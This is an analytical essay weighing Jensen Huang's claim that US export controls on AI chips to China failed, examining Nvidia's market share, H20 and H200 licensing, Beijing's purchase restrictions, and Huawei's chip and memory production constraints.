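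Huang and Patel each have a point, but about different customers. Anthropic can pay engineers to make its models run well on several kinds of chip. A small company in Southeast Asia that downloads a free Chinese model will probably use whatever hardware runs it best without extra work, and Huang worries that that hardware will one day be Huawei's. By his own account, this had not happened yet. He told Patel that China's open models were still built on American technology, although later in the conversation he said that the controls had forced China's whole AI industry to concentrate on its own chip designs.

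### Four meanings of "failure"

Whether the conclusion follows depends on what "failure" means, and Huang did not say. It could mean at least four things.

| Meaning | What would show it | What Huang offered |
|---|---|---|
| The controls hurt American sellers | Sales lost because of the controls | The fall in market share and the H20 write-off |
| The controls did not stop Chinese AI | Capable Chinese models and continuing research | Researchers carried on, and companies could use more chips |
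| The controls did not slow Chinese AI | A comparison with what China would have done with free access to American chips | The statement that "nothing changed" |
| The controls did more harm than good | A weighing of all the costs against all the benefits | Several costs, and no estimate of the benefits |

Huang's case is strongest on harm to American sellers. If the controls caused even part of the fall in market share, they hurt Nvidia. But a ban on selling something nearly always costs the seller money, and the officials who wrote this one knew that, so lost sales alone don't show that the policy failed.

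Huang also has good grounds for saying that the controls did not stop Chinese AI, but the officials' goal was to keep a large lead, not to stop it.

Huang's premises barely address the important question of whether the controls slowed Chinese AI. Chinese researchers who carry on with worse chips may be working at full speed or at half speed. The argument about cheap power would support his claim if China could replace every missing American chip, but Huang asserted that it could without giving numbers. Smith (2026) took the opposite view in *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate*, writing that the controls "are holding back Chinese AI".

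The claim that the controls did more harm than good depends heavily on how much they slowed China. If they didn't slow it at all, they brought almost no benefit on this front, and Nvidia's losses alone would outweigh it. If they slowed it a good deal, the claim depends on whether the lost sales, the stronger Huawei and the danger to CUDA outweigh that benefit. Huang listed the harms and treated the benefit as zero. He also left out the military purposes that BIS had put first.

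Huang's argument gives good reasons to think that the controls were expensive and did not end Chinese AI research. To show that they were a failure, he would also need evidence of what China would have achieved with American chips, and he provided none in Taipei.

### How he restated the claim

Huang made the case again on 28 May, a week after the Taipei session, in prepared remarks to investors. In NVIDIA's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), he left out the word "failure" but said that America had based its controls on chip exports to China on the "clearly wrong" assumption that China could not make AI chips. In Taipei he had attacked a similar assumption, that America was the only provider of AI, which he said was the basis of the Diffusion Rule.

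It fits them badly. Officials who thought that China could not make such chips would have had little reason to restrict its chipmaking equipment.

Huang also told investors that China already had AI and that the question was whether its huge market would run on American platforms. This framed the lost sales as a strategic problem for the United States and made the speed of Chinese research seem irrelevant. Sternlicht (2025), in *Nvidia’s CEO blasted Trump policy that will cost the company $10.5 billion*, pointed out that Huang criticised the H20 restrictions without naming Trump, then praised Trump by name for ending the Diffusion Rule.

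In June, Huang told CNN that the controls were not achieving their goals, "whatever those goals are that were being discussed initially" (Rogelberg, 2025, *Nvidia is nixing China from its financial forecasts*). He added that governments should state such goals clearly and test them over time. This is sensible advice, but it is hard to reconcile with his verdict, since nobody can tell whether a policy has missed its goal without knowing what the goal was.

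The market-share figure became more dramatic. By October 2025, Fortune reported, Huang was describing a fall from 95% to zero.

Huang did not make a direct claim about the speed of China's AI progress until 3 December 2025, when he spoke at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He said people had expected China's AI industry to suffer a setback without American companies, and that this "absolutely has not happened". In the same conversation, which CSIS published as *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), he said the United States was "generations ahead" on chips and about six months ahead on the best models. These statements can all be true, but with better chips, China's best models might have been only three months behind.

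His warning at that event was mostly about the future. He said China's chip industry was doubling every year, while the industry elsewhere grew by 20% to 30%. At those rates, an industry a tenth the size of its rival would match it in size in about five years, though it might still make worse chips.

By 2026, Washington had agreed to let Nvidia sell some chips to China again, but Beijing had become the obstacle. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), from March, Huang said this didn't surprise him, because China naturally wanted to develop its own technology. He blamed Nvidia's time out of the market, during which Huawei had a record year and five or six Chinese AI chip companies went public. But if Beijing wanted its own chips all along, some of Nvidia's losses might have come even without American controls.

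Huang made his fullest version of the argument, and his biggest concessions, in the April debate with Patel. He called forcing Nvidia out of China a "policy mistake" that had accelerated the Chinese chip industry. But he also said that the United States should always have the best technology, have the most of it, and have it first. He said nobody was proposing to ship everything to China at all times. His position therefore leaves room for some export controls, and the disagreement is about where to set the limit.

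Huang said that Nvidia would beat Huawei in China because its chips were much better, and also that China would do the same things without Nvidia. Patel told him that these claims seemed to conflict. Huang replied that people without a better choice take the only one they have.

This explains why Chinese companies buy from Huawei, but not how they lose nothing by doing so. When Patel said that better chips meant more computing power and therefore better models, Huang said that Nvidia's chips were better because they were easier to program. But easier programming saves researchers time, and a laboratory that loses that time will usually progress more slowly.

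He softened his verdict further that month on Memos to the President, a podcast from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group. The episode, *Jensen Huang on Generative Computing, Re-industrialization, & Physical AI* (2026), came out on 30 April. According to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China*, Huang said that giving up a market the size of China probably made little strategic sense and had "already largely backfired". "Maybe it made sense at the time," he added, but policy had to keep up with events.

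"Backfired" is in one way a stronger word than "failure", because it means a policy produced the opposite of what its makers wanted. But Huang was now talking more about the loss of the market than about the controls themselves, and he allowed, as he had not in Taipei, that the original decision might have been reasonable. PC Gamer's *'In China we have now dropped to zero'* noted that Huang still did not explain how selling China the best available chips would keep the United States ahead.

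In November 2026, Huang's resignation and return as chief executive drew attention to his motives. The Straits Times' *Everything Jensen Huang said about China is out the window* (2026) appeared during the affair. Mueller, in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, complained that the scandal had distracted from whether the controls were wise, and argued, much as Huang had, that they were bad for American technological leadership. Mueller is right that the scandal can't settle that question, but it does give people a reason to check Huang's figures.

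By 2 December Huang was defending licensed sales to China as a way to preserve American influence, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). He warned that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market.

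## How Nvidia lost the Chinese market

Huang's first premise was that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% in four years. Five months later, in an interview covered by Ma (2025) in *Nvidia went from 95% market share in China to 0%*, he said that the share was zero, that the company was "100% out of China", and that its financial forecasts assumed it would stay out.

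Outside estimates support the 50% figure fairly well. The 95% figure is hard to check, and the zero figure is true only if the market is defined narrowly.

### Counting the chips

The 95% figure is Huang's own. He repeated it to the Associated Press in 2026, in an interview quoted in *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), and said that Nvidia had been "competing just fine" before the controls. The nearest outside check is an estimate by the brokerage firm Bernstein, reported in Neowin's *Nvidia may lose more market share in China if export restrictions persist*. Bernstein estimated that Chinese companies supplied 17% of the country's AI chips in 2023, the first full year of the controls, which leaves 83% for Nvidia and all other foreign suppliers. Nvidia could well have had about 95% before the controls, but Bernstein's estimate doesn't confirm it.

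Estimates of Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market in 2025 agree closely. Bernstein put it at about 54%, down from 66% in 2024, according to TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025). The market research firm IDC counted cards (chips mounted on boards for use in servers) and got 55%. According to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*, Nvidia shipped about 2.2 million of the roughly 4 million AI cards shipped to Chinese buyers that year. Chinese companies shipped 1.65 million, nearly half of them Huawei's.

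IDC's next count is hard to reconcile with Huang's figure of zero. IDC found that Nvidia shipped 678,000 cards in China in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). That was 44% fewer than a year earlier, but still more than Huawei's 572,000.

| Period | Nvidia's share | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | Nearly 95% | Huang |
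| 2024 | 66% | Bernstein |
| May 2025 | 50% | Huang |
| 2025 | 54% | Bernstein |
| 2025 | 55% | IDC, counting cards |
| October 2025 | 0% | Huang |
| First half of 2026 | 34% | IDC, counting cards |
| 2026 | 8% | Bernstein's forecast, December 2025 |

Huang and IDC are almost certainly counting different things. Huang seems to have meant the advanced data-centre chips that Nvidia itself sells to Chinese customers with American permission. IDC counted cards shipped in China and did not say which products made up Nvidia's 34%. *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that IDC also did not say whether it had included the B200 and B300, two of Nvidia's newest chips, which the company is not allowed to sell to China.

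IDC's figure of 678,000 cards was a fall of 44%, which implies that Nvidia shipped about 1.2 million in the first half of 2025. That leaves about a million of the year's 2.2 million for the second half, when Nvidia sold hardly any H20s and Huang was saying he had nothing left to lose in China. These must have been something other than H20s. They could be less powerful cards that need no licence, or smuggled chips. IDC's count doesn't separate the two, so it doesn't show how much of the 34% is business Nvidia actually has.

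Estimates of Nvidia's market share depend as much on whether they count chips or computing power as on their source. Suppose Chinese buyers take 100 chips, 34 from Nvidia and 66 Huawei 910Cs, and a 910C does 40% of the work of an H200 (Dwarkesh Patel put it at between a third and a half). Nvidia's share by units is 34%, but its share of computing power is 56% if its chips are all H200s and 16% if they are all H20s, which have about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed. The true mix is unknown, and many Chinese chips are weaker than the 910C, which would raise Nvidia's share of computing power.

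Measuring the market by revenue gives yet another result, because IDC counts every card equally and prices differ so much. The RTX Pro 5500, an Nvidia graphics card weak enough to export freely, has a sticker price of around $12,000. In late October 2026, a seller in mainland China was offering a server with eight H200s for more than 6 million yuan, or over $100,000 per chip. The comparison is rough, because the server price is unofficial and covers more than the chips.

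Li (2026) reported in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Chinese suppliers had passed half of the market, while Nvidia kept its lead in chips for training the most advanced models. American officials cared most about that use.

Bernstein's 8% forecast for 2026 looks far too low next to IDC's 34%, which is a reason to treat forecasts carefully. However, Bernstein may have been measuring something other than cards, and IDC's figure covers only half a year. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reported a forecast that foreign companies would be left with a tenth of the market. Whether that would be a disaster for Nvidia depends on how large the market is.

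Nvidia's revenue from China, including Hong Kong, more than doubled during the years in which, by Huang's account, it lost about half of the market. Its annual reports list $7.1 billion for the financial year that ended in January 2022, before the controls, and $17.1 billion for the year that ended in January 2025. These totals include gaming cards and other products, and are based on billing addresses. Nvidia would probably have sold much more without the controls, so for the period before April 2025, "lost the market" means that it missed out on growth, since the business disappeared only after that.

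### What the H20 requirement cost

When BIS began to require a licence for the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion for H20s it had already made and supplies it had promised to buy. On 28 May it reported a charge of $4.5 billion in its results, less than it had warned of because it had found other uses for some of the materials.

Lost sales were a separate, larger item. Sternlicht reported that Nvidia expected to forfeit $10.5 billion in revenue in the first half of the year. The company's figure combined $2.5 billion of H20s that it could not ship in the quarter to April with about $8 billion in lost sales the following quarter. Two days before the Taipei session, Huang had given Stratechery a higher figure, saying Nvidia had walked away from $15 billion of sales.

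It is tempting to add the charge to the lost sales, but that counts some of the damage twice. Say that Nvidia had already spent $4.5 billion on chips that it would have sold for $10.5 billion. With the sales it would have made $6 billion, and without them it lost $4.5 billion. The difference is $10.5 billion, which already includes the wasted chips. (In reality the two figures don't cover exactly the same goods, so this is only approximately right.)

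These were serious amounts for Nvidia in the spring of 2025, when the $4.5 billion charge equaled about a tenth of its quarterly revenue of $44.1 billion. By late 2026 they were much smaller relative to the company's size. Nvidia reported net income of $65.3 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, on revenue of $115.8 billion, up from $57.0 billion a year earlier. At that rate, it takes in $4.5 billion of revenue in under four days and $10.5 billion in a little more than eight.

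Nvidia's growth came almost entirely from outside China. According to the company, quarterly revenue had already reached $68.1 billion in the quarter to January 2026, before licensed H200s had arrived in China in large numbers. If Huang is right that the Chinese market was worth $50 billion a year, winning all of it would add $12.5 billion a quarter, or about 11% of revenue in the latest quarter.

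That overstates what Nvidia lost, since it would not have won every sale and can't make unlimited chips. TSMC's factories have been the bottleneck for much of the AI boom. When factory capacity is short, Nvidia can make chips for American customers instead of Chinese ones, often at a better price. The H20s of April 2025 were an exception because Nvidia had already built them only for Chinese buyers.

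The controls cost Nvidia a great deal of money, but its revenue still more than doubled in a year. Huang is right that the policy damaged an American company, though so far it has not weakened Nvidia's ability to invest in new chips.

### The H20 returns and China declines it

In the summer of 2025 the US government began to relax its chip export controls, which provides the closest thing to a test of Huang's premise. If the controls alone had shut Nvidia out of China, relaxing them should have let it back in.

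In mid-July, three months after the licence requirement, Nvidia announced that the US government had assured it of licences for the H20. The government granted them in August in exchange for 15% of the revenue, as Ma reported. The arrangement also covered certain AMD chips. It was legally strange, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export control law forbids the government to charge fees for licence applications. Nvidia told investors in August that officials expected the 15% but had published no regulation requiring it.

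The dispute over the 15% mattered very little, because China did not want the chips. On 31 July the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a "backdoor", a hidden way for an outsider to track or disable it. The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor, and Nvidia denied that any existed. The worry had some basis, since members of the US Congress had proposed a law that would make exported chips report their location.

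Chinese regulators then reportedly told companies not to buy the chips Nvidia had designed to meet the export rules. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%* also links the fall to the Chinese government's pressure on data centres to use domestic chips. In September the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had ordered the biggest technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made specially for China. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, whereas before the ban it had expected to sell about $8 billion in a single quarter.

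In July Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said on television that the United States was selling China its fourth-best chips and that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times later reported that Chinese leaders found his remarks insulting and that the remarks contributed to the decision to discourage purchases.

Lutnick's reasoning was a blunt version of Huang's platform argument, that America benefits when the world's developers depend on its chips. That argument gives Beijing as much reason to refuse the chips as it gives Washington to sell them. Huang's case for exporting works only if the Chinese government overlooks this or decides it needs the chips too badly to refuse them.

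### The H200 and its conditions

In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25%. The H200 was no longer Nvidia's best product, but it was far better than the H20. It has more memory than the H100 and the same arithmetic speed, so its total processing performance is also about 15,800.

BIS changed its licensing policy in January 2026 to accommodate the decision. It had normally refused applications for such chips, but would now review them case by case if the chip had a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is under both limits, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are not.

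The exporter also had to meet a series of conditions:

- American customers must have enough of the chip, and making it for China must not take factory capacity away from them.
- Total shipments to China, measured by processing performance, may not exceed half of what the company has shipped of that product in the United States.
- The buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use.
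- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they go to China.

The last condition, testing in the United States, gives the government a way to collect its 25%. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so they have to be imported for testing. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the government charges a 25% tariff when they arrive, before they go on to China. Its share is therefore a tax on imports, which the Constitution allows.

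After that, the US moved quickly. By May the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which owns TikTok. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three unnamed people, that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to speed up the approvals. If the report is right, it is harder to blame American paperwork for what followed.

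Very few H200 chips reached China. On 14 July, Kessler told a congressional committee that the quantity sent to the mainland and Hong Kong was so small that "it's trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) also reported that more buyers had been licensed but deliveries were negligible.

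If H200 deliveries were trivial up to mid-July, as Kessler's testimony indicates, they can't account for the 678,000 Nvidia cards in IDC's market-share figures for the first half of the year.

### How many H200s China received

Beijing let some H200 chips through during the summer. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 by mid-August, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which cited the Financial Times. The United States had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000. Chinese regulators wanted the companies to keep the rest outside the mainland to protect demand for domestic chips, and said they could send them to Hong Kong, which has its own customs border. James (2026) judged in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the shipments were already too late for Nvidia.

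AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported that by early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, and that several big mainland internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Small additional quantities had entered the mainland through intermediaries. An earlier report in The Information suggested that Beijing might eventually approve fewer than 200,000 in total.

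On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, gave the first solid sales figure. AsiaOne reported that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, to China in the quarter to 25 October. Kress said Nvidia had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to start again, but she did not say why.

The $2.4 billion and the 600,000 chips are inconsistent, because together they imply a price of $4,000 per chip. Nobody sells H200s for that little, and even the much weaker RTX Pro 5500 lists for three times as much. At an assumed price of $30,000, $2.4 billion would pay for 80,000 chips. Nvidia may not yet have counted some of the Hong Kong chips as sales, or may have booked them to buyers elsewhere. Some may have come through other channels. The estimate of 600,000, which comes from two unnamed people, may also be too high.

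The number of H200s China received can therefore only be given as a range. Tens of thousands reached the big mainland companies through approved imports. Nvidia's revenue suggests that it sold about 80,000 to China under licence in the quarter, if the assumed price is about right, but some of those probably never left Hong Kong. Even the full $2.4 billion was only 2% of Nvidia's revenue for the quarter.

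Chinese companies still wanted the chips. By the end of October, the asking price of that eight-chip H200 server in mainland China was about three times what it had been a year earlier, according to a person who spoke to Reuters. Servers with Blackwell chips were on offer for more than 20 million yuan. With a large stock just across the border, the price would be unlikely to rise this much unless something kept the chips there. Washington had already licensed them, so the obstacle was the Chinese government.

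### Would Beijing have refused anyway?

The reopening shows that American rules were not the only obstacle by late 2025, though they may once have been the main one. Lifting a restriction after three years doesn't undo its effects, because the Chinese side has changed its plans in the meantime.

In Huang's telling, the controls themselves caused China's refusal to buy Nvidia's chips. Nvidia had nearly the whole market as long as it could sell freely. Then it became an unreliable supplier to any Chinese company planning a data centre. The US government banned Nvidia's best chips and then the versions Nvidia made to comply. In 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, then allowed them again within a few months for a fee. This would have given the Chinese government good reason to promote other suppliers even if it had no industrial ambitions of its own. Bernstein wrote that those suppliers also had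 a "unique opportunity" because the controls meant they did not have to compete with the best foreign chips.

The Associated Press likewise reported that Beijing had switched to encouraging domestic chips by the time Huang persuaded Trump to allow H200 sales.

The other reading is that Beijing would have replaced foreign chips as soon as it could, and the controls gave it a convenient reason. It had wanted to replace them long before October 2022. In 2014 it set up a national fund to invest in the chip industry, and in 2015 it published Made in China 2025, a plan to reduce the country's dependence on foreign technology in chips and other fields. Huang himself said in March 2026 that China naturally wanted to develop its own technology.

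One weakness in this argument is that Nvidia still dominated in 2022, after Beijing had pursued the policy for about eight years. Replacing a supplier requires a product that customers will accept, and Chinese companies with free access to Nvidia's best chips had little reason to accept an inferior substitute. They would have had even less reason if Nvidia had been selling them H100s in 2023 and Blackwells in 2025.

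But the timing of the controls makes any before-and-after comparison unreliable. BIS issued the first rule on 7 October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Within two months, AI chips went from a specialised product to something every major government worried about. Beijing might then have become much less willing to depend on an American company for them even without the controls, and the data would look the same. Washington had also sanctioned Huawei in 2019, so Nvidia's 95% share before the controls does not show how Beijing behaves without American pressure.

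The way China has rationed the H200 is a better clue to its motives than the timing. The Information reported in July 2026 that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could buy limited numbers for training, but wanted companies to put Chinese processors first for inference, the work of running a finished model. Chinese chips are furthest behind in training, so Beijing seems to be letting in roughly what its own industry can't yet supply and keeping out the rest. That fits a government protecting an industry much better than one that mainly wanted to punish the United States or really believed the chips contained backdoors.

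Even without export controls, a government with that aim would probably have squeezed Nvidia eventually. It would have had to wait until domestic chips were good enough for some of the work, which would have taken longer without the customers that the controls sent to domestic chipmakers. The controls therefore most likely brought forward China's refusal of Nvidia's chips, though nobody has produced a good estimate of how far. Huang is close to right to blame the controls for the loss of the market if they brought it forward by ten years, but if it was two, most of the loss was coming anyway.

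Some of the loss is easier to attribute. In 2023 and 2024, American rules stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips in China, where they had no serious local competitor. In spring 2025, Nvidia lost its H20 sales because of another American decision, and Chinese companies had been ordering the chip until then. From August 2025, the immediate cause came from the Chinese side. In his "95% to zero" claim, Huang combines these periods and blames Washington for the whole loss.

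Anyone who believes the controls hardened Beijing against Nvidia has less reason to expect that lifting them would undo the damage, which weakens the figure as an argument for lifting them. What happened with the H20 and the H200 supports this.

Nvidia may still recover some of the business with weaker chips. Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, with a combined sticker price above $35 billion. IDC counted about 4 million AI cards of all makes in China in 2025, so deliveries on that scale would greatly increase Nvidia's unit share if IDC counts the card. But the orders may not lead to deliveries, since the Chinese government stopped companies from buying the RTX Pro 6000D a year earlier.

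## Whether the controls sped up China's own chip industry

Huang's third premise was that the controls gave Chinese chip companies the energy and government support to develop faster. Their sales have grown. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from a little over 300,000 a year earlier, according to IDC figures in Eastmoney's *华为AI芯片中国市场出货量逼近英伟达* (2026). But some of that growth would have come without the controls, and higher sales don't show that a company is catching up with its rival, because it can sell every chip it makes and still fall further behind.

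The controls sent customers to Huawei, but they also covered chipmaking equipment and advanced memory, which made it harder for Huawei to supply those customers. So far the supply problem has mattered more than the added demand, at least for how much computing power China can produce.

### Customers, money and software

For decades the Chinese government pressed companies to buy Chinese chips, but they mostly resisted because foreign ones were better. Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell argue in CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* that the controls changed the buyers' minds. A company that could suddenly lose its foreign supplier has its own reason to try a local one.

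Those purchases pay for the next generation of chips. Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year, according to Tom's Hardware. Other companies have benefited too. Alibaba has reportedly delivered more than 100,000 units of a chip that it compares to Nvidia's H20, and at least nine Chinese makers have passed 10,000 in shipments or orders, according to CSIS.

Using the chips should also improve their software, though this has gone more slowly. Huawei released CANN, its alternative to Nvidia's CUDA, in 2018. According to the research group Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia.

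Huawei can learn from a failure like that, because a leading laboratory that pushes a chip hard exposes faults that ordinary customers never find. The chipmaker can fix some in software and others in its next design. Nvidia has improved its products this way for years. Huawei has already changed the hardware of its latest chip, the Ascend 950, to support CUDA's style of programming. But Epoch AI judges that CANN is still years behind, and that Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia when they can get it.

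### Why controls on chips and on equipment can have opposite effects

If the United States had banned only the sale of AI chips, Huawei would have had a protected market and the world's best chipmaking machines. That would probably have been the fastest way to build up a Chinese rival to Nvidia. If it had banned only the sale of chipmaking equipment, Chinese companies would have kept buying from Nvidia, and Huawei would have had few customers and poor factories.

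The 2022 rule blocked both. According to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, officials also wanted the rule to stop China from building its own advanced chipmaking equipment, by cutting its toolmakers off from Western components.

With both kinds of control in force, the result depends on whether Huawei is short of customers or short of chips. By 2026 it was short of chips. At its annual conference in September, the company admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Another customer adds little to the output of a company that already sells everything it makes. The extra demand may raise prices and give the company a stronger reason to expand production, but it still needs machines and memory to do so.

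The equipment controls have helped Chinese toolmakers for the same reason that the chip controls helped Huawei. Before the controls, Chinese companies supplied about 10% to 15% of the chipmaking equipment sold in China. Their share rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, according to CSIS, and reached 40% for the machines that etch silicon and deposit thin films on it. This is the best evidence in the supply chain for Huang's premise. However, most of these gains are probably in equipment for older kinds of chips, which is of little help in making Huawei's Ascend chips.

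### What Chinese factories can make

SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes Ascend processors on a 7-nanometre process. The name refers to a generation of technology, not the size of anything on the chip. To make much more advanced chips, SMIC would need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light of a very short wavelength to print very fine patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and it is not allowed to sell them to China.

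SMIC relies on older machines and prints a single layer in several passes, which is slow, and each pass adds cost and another chance of error. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best mass-production process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, against 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips. Scientists in Shenzhen have reportedly built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, but Epoch AI doesn't expect China's own machines to make a difference until after 2030.

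A factory also has to throw away the chips that don't work. Chipmakers call the share that do work the yield, and it falls quickly as chips get bigger, because a larger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect. In the simplest model:

**Yield = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)**

In an example from Epoch AI, if 70% of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work, only 12% of AI chips measuring 800 square millimetres would work at the same defect rate. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, contains two dies, or pieces of silicon, of about 665 square millimetres each. The same calculation suggests that about 18% of those dies would work, compared with about 35% of the 400-square-millimetre dies in the Ascend 950. SMIC's true defect rate is not public, so these percentages are only illustrations, but they show why Huawei would accept a smaller chip as it came to rely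 more on SMIC.

Huawei had not relied much on SMIC before. In 2023 and 2024 TSMC made nearly 3 million Ascend dies for Huawei, which had breached the controls by ordering them through another company. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimated that the dies were equivalent to about a million H100s. Much of Huawei's success in 2025 therefore depended on dies made in Taiwan, and is weak evidence of what the controls did for Chinese factories.

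SMIC has since expanded, and its capacity probably no longer limits how many Ascends Huawei can make. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that SMIC's advanced lines could process 45,000 wafers (the discs from which factories cut chips) a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, while Ascend would need 20,000 at most. SMIC takes about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Ascend processor, compared with about three at TSMC.

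### The shortage of memory

Memory now sets that limit. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies placed beside the processor. The United States restricted exports of HBM to China in December 2024. Chinese companies had anticipated this and bought about 13 million stacks, according to Epoch AI. A 910C uses eight, so the stockpile was enough for more than 1.5 million chips before losses. Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026.

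CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is trying to replace the foreign supply. In late October 2026, it planned to start producing HBM3E, a recent version of high-bandwidth memory, within two months, although only 20% to 30% of its chips worked. The South Korean company SK Hynix gets about 70%, according to Popa (2026) in *CXMT to start AI memory production*. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, linked the decision to China's memory shortage and the restrictions on equipment. A company with a comfortable supply would be unlikely to start production at that yield.

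A month later, no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without saying who made it.

Huawei has also designed around the shortage of fast memory. It sells the Ascend 950 in two versions with the same processor. The 950DT has fast memory, while the 950PR appears to use memory closer to that in phones and laptops and has half the memory bandwidth of the older 910C. Huawei recommends the 950PR for processing a user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and keeps the fast memory for chips that generate the answer.

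### How much computing power Huawei produces

Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differed by a factor of four. That June, the US Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips. People familiar with Huawei's plans said 300,000 to 400,000. SemiAnalysis later projected 805,000, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. IDC counted 1.65 million cards shipped in China that year, a little under half of them Huawei's, which supports the highest figure. The Commerce Department may have underestimated how many TSMC dies Huawei still had.

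A 910C counts as about 0.79 H100 equivalents, the usual unit for comparing AI chips, based on its rated speed. The estimates for 2025 therefore range from about 160,000 to 640,000 H100 equivalents. The true figure is probably a little below the top of that range, because some of the chips were the weaker 910B.

For 2026, Epoch AI worked out how many chips each source of memory could support, and arrived at 1.5 million. This is how its estimate converts:

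| Chip | Memory | Units | H100s per chip | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.51 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.51 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | | 880,000 |

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100 equivalents in the same year, so Huawei's share is just under 4%, or 6% at the most favourable end of the estimate.

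The total of 1.5 million may be too high. The row for Chinese HBM looks doubtful because nobody in China was making it in volume in late November. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported a plan for up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, which at two dies per chip makes only 800,000 chips. IDC counted 572,000 in the first half of the year, which implies about 1.1 million for the full year if the second half was no better. With the same mix of chips, 800,000 to 1.5 million units equal 470,000 to 880,000 H100 equivalents, or 2% to 4% of Nvidia's output.

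Other Chinese makers don't change the total much. They shipped roughly 850,000 cards in 2025, by IDC's count. If the average card was as powerful as an H20, they added about 130,000 H100 equivalents.

Huang said at CSIS in December 2025 that China's chip industry was doubling every year. By Epoch AI's figures, the number of chips Huawei produced nearly doubled in 2026, but their combined computing power probably grew by only about 40%, because the new Ascend 950 is less powerful than the 910C it is replacing.

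### One chip and one cluster against Nvidia's

The Ascend 950DT performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, roughly half as many as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Its memory bandwidth, 4 terabytes a second, is slightly higher than the H100's. Nvidia's B300 has twice the 950DT's bandwidth and almost seven times its speed on 4-bit numbers, which companies increasingly use to run models.

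The gap between the best Western and Chinese chips was smaller not long ago. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that the best Western chip was about ten times as fast as the best Chinese one in 2018, but that Nvidia's B200 was only three times as fast as Huawei's 910C. This apparently steady progress under the controls relied partly on foreign parts. Many 910Cs contained TSMC dies and Korean memory, and when Huawei had to rely more on Chinese suppliers, its next chip was slower.

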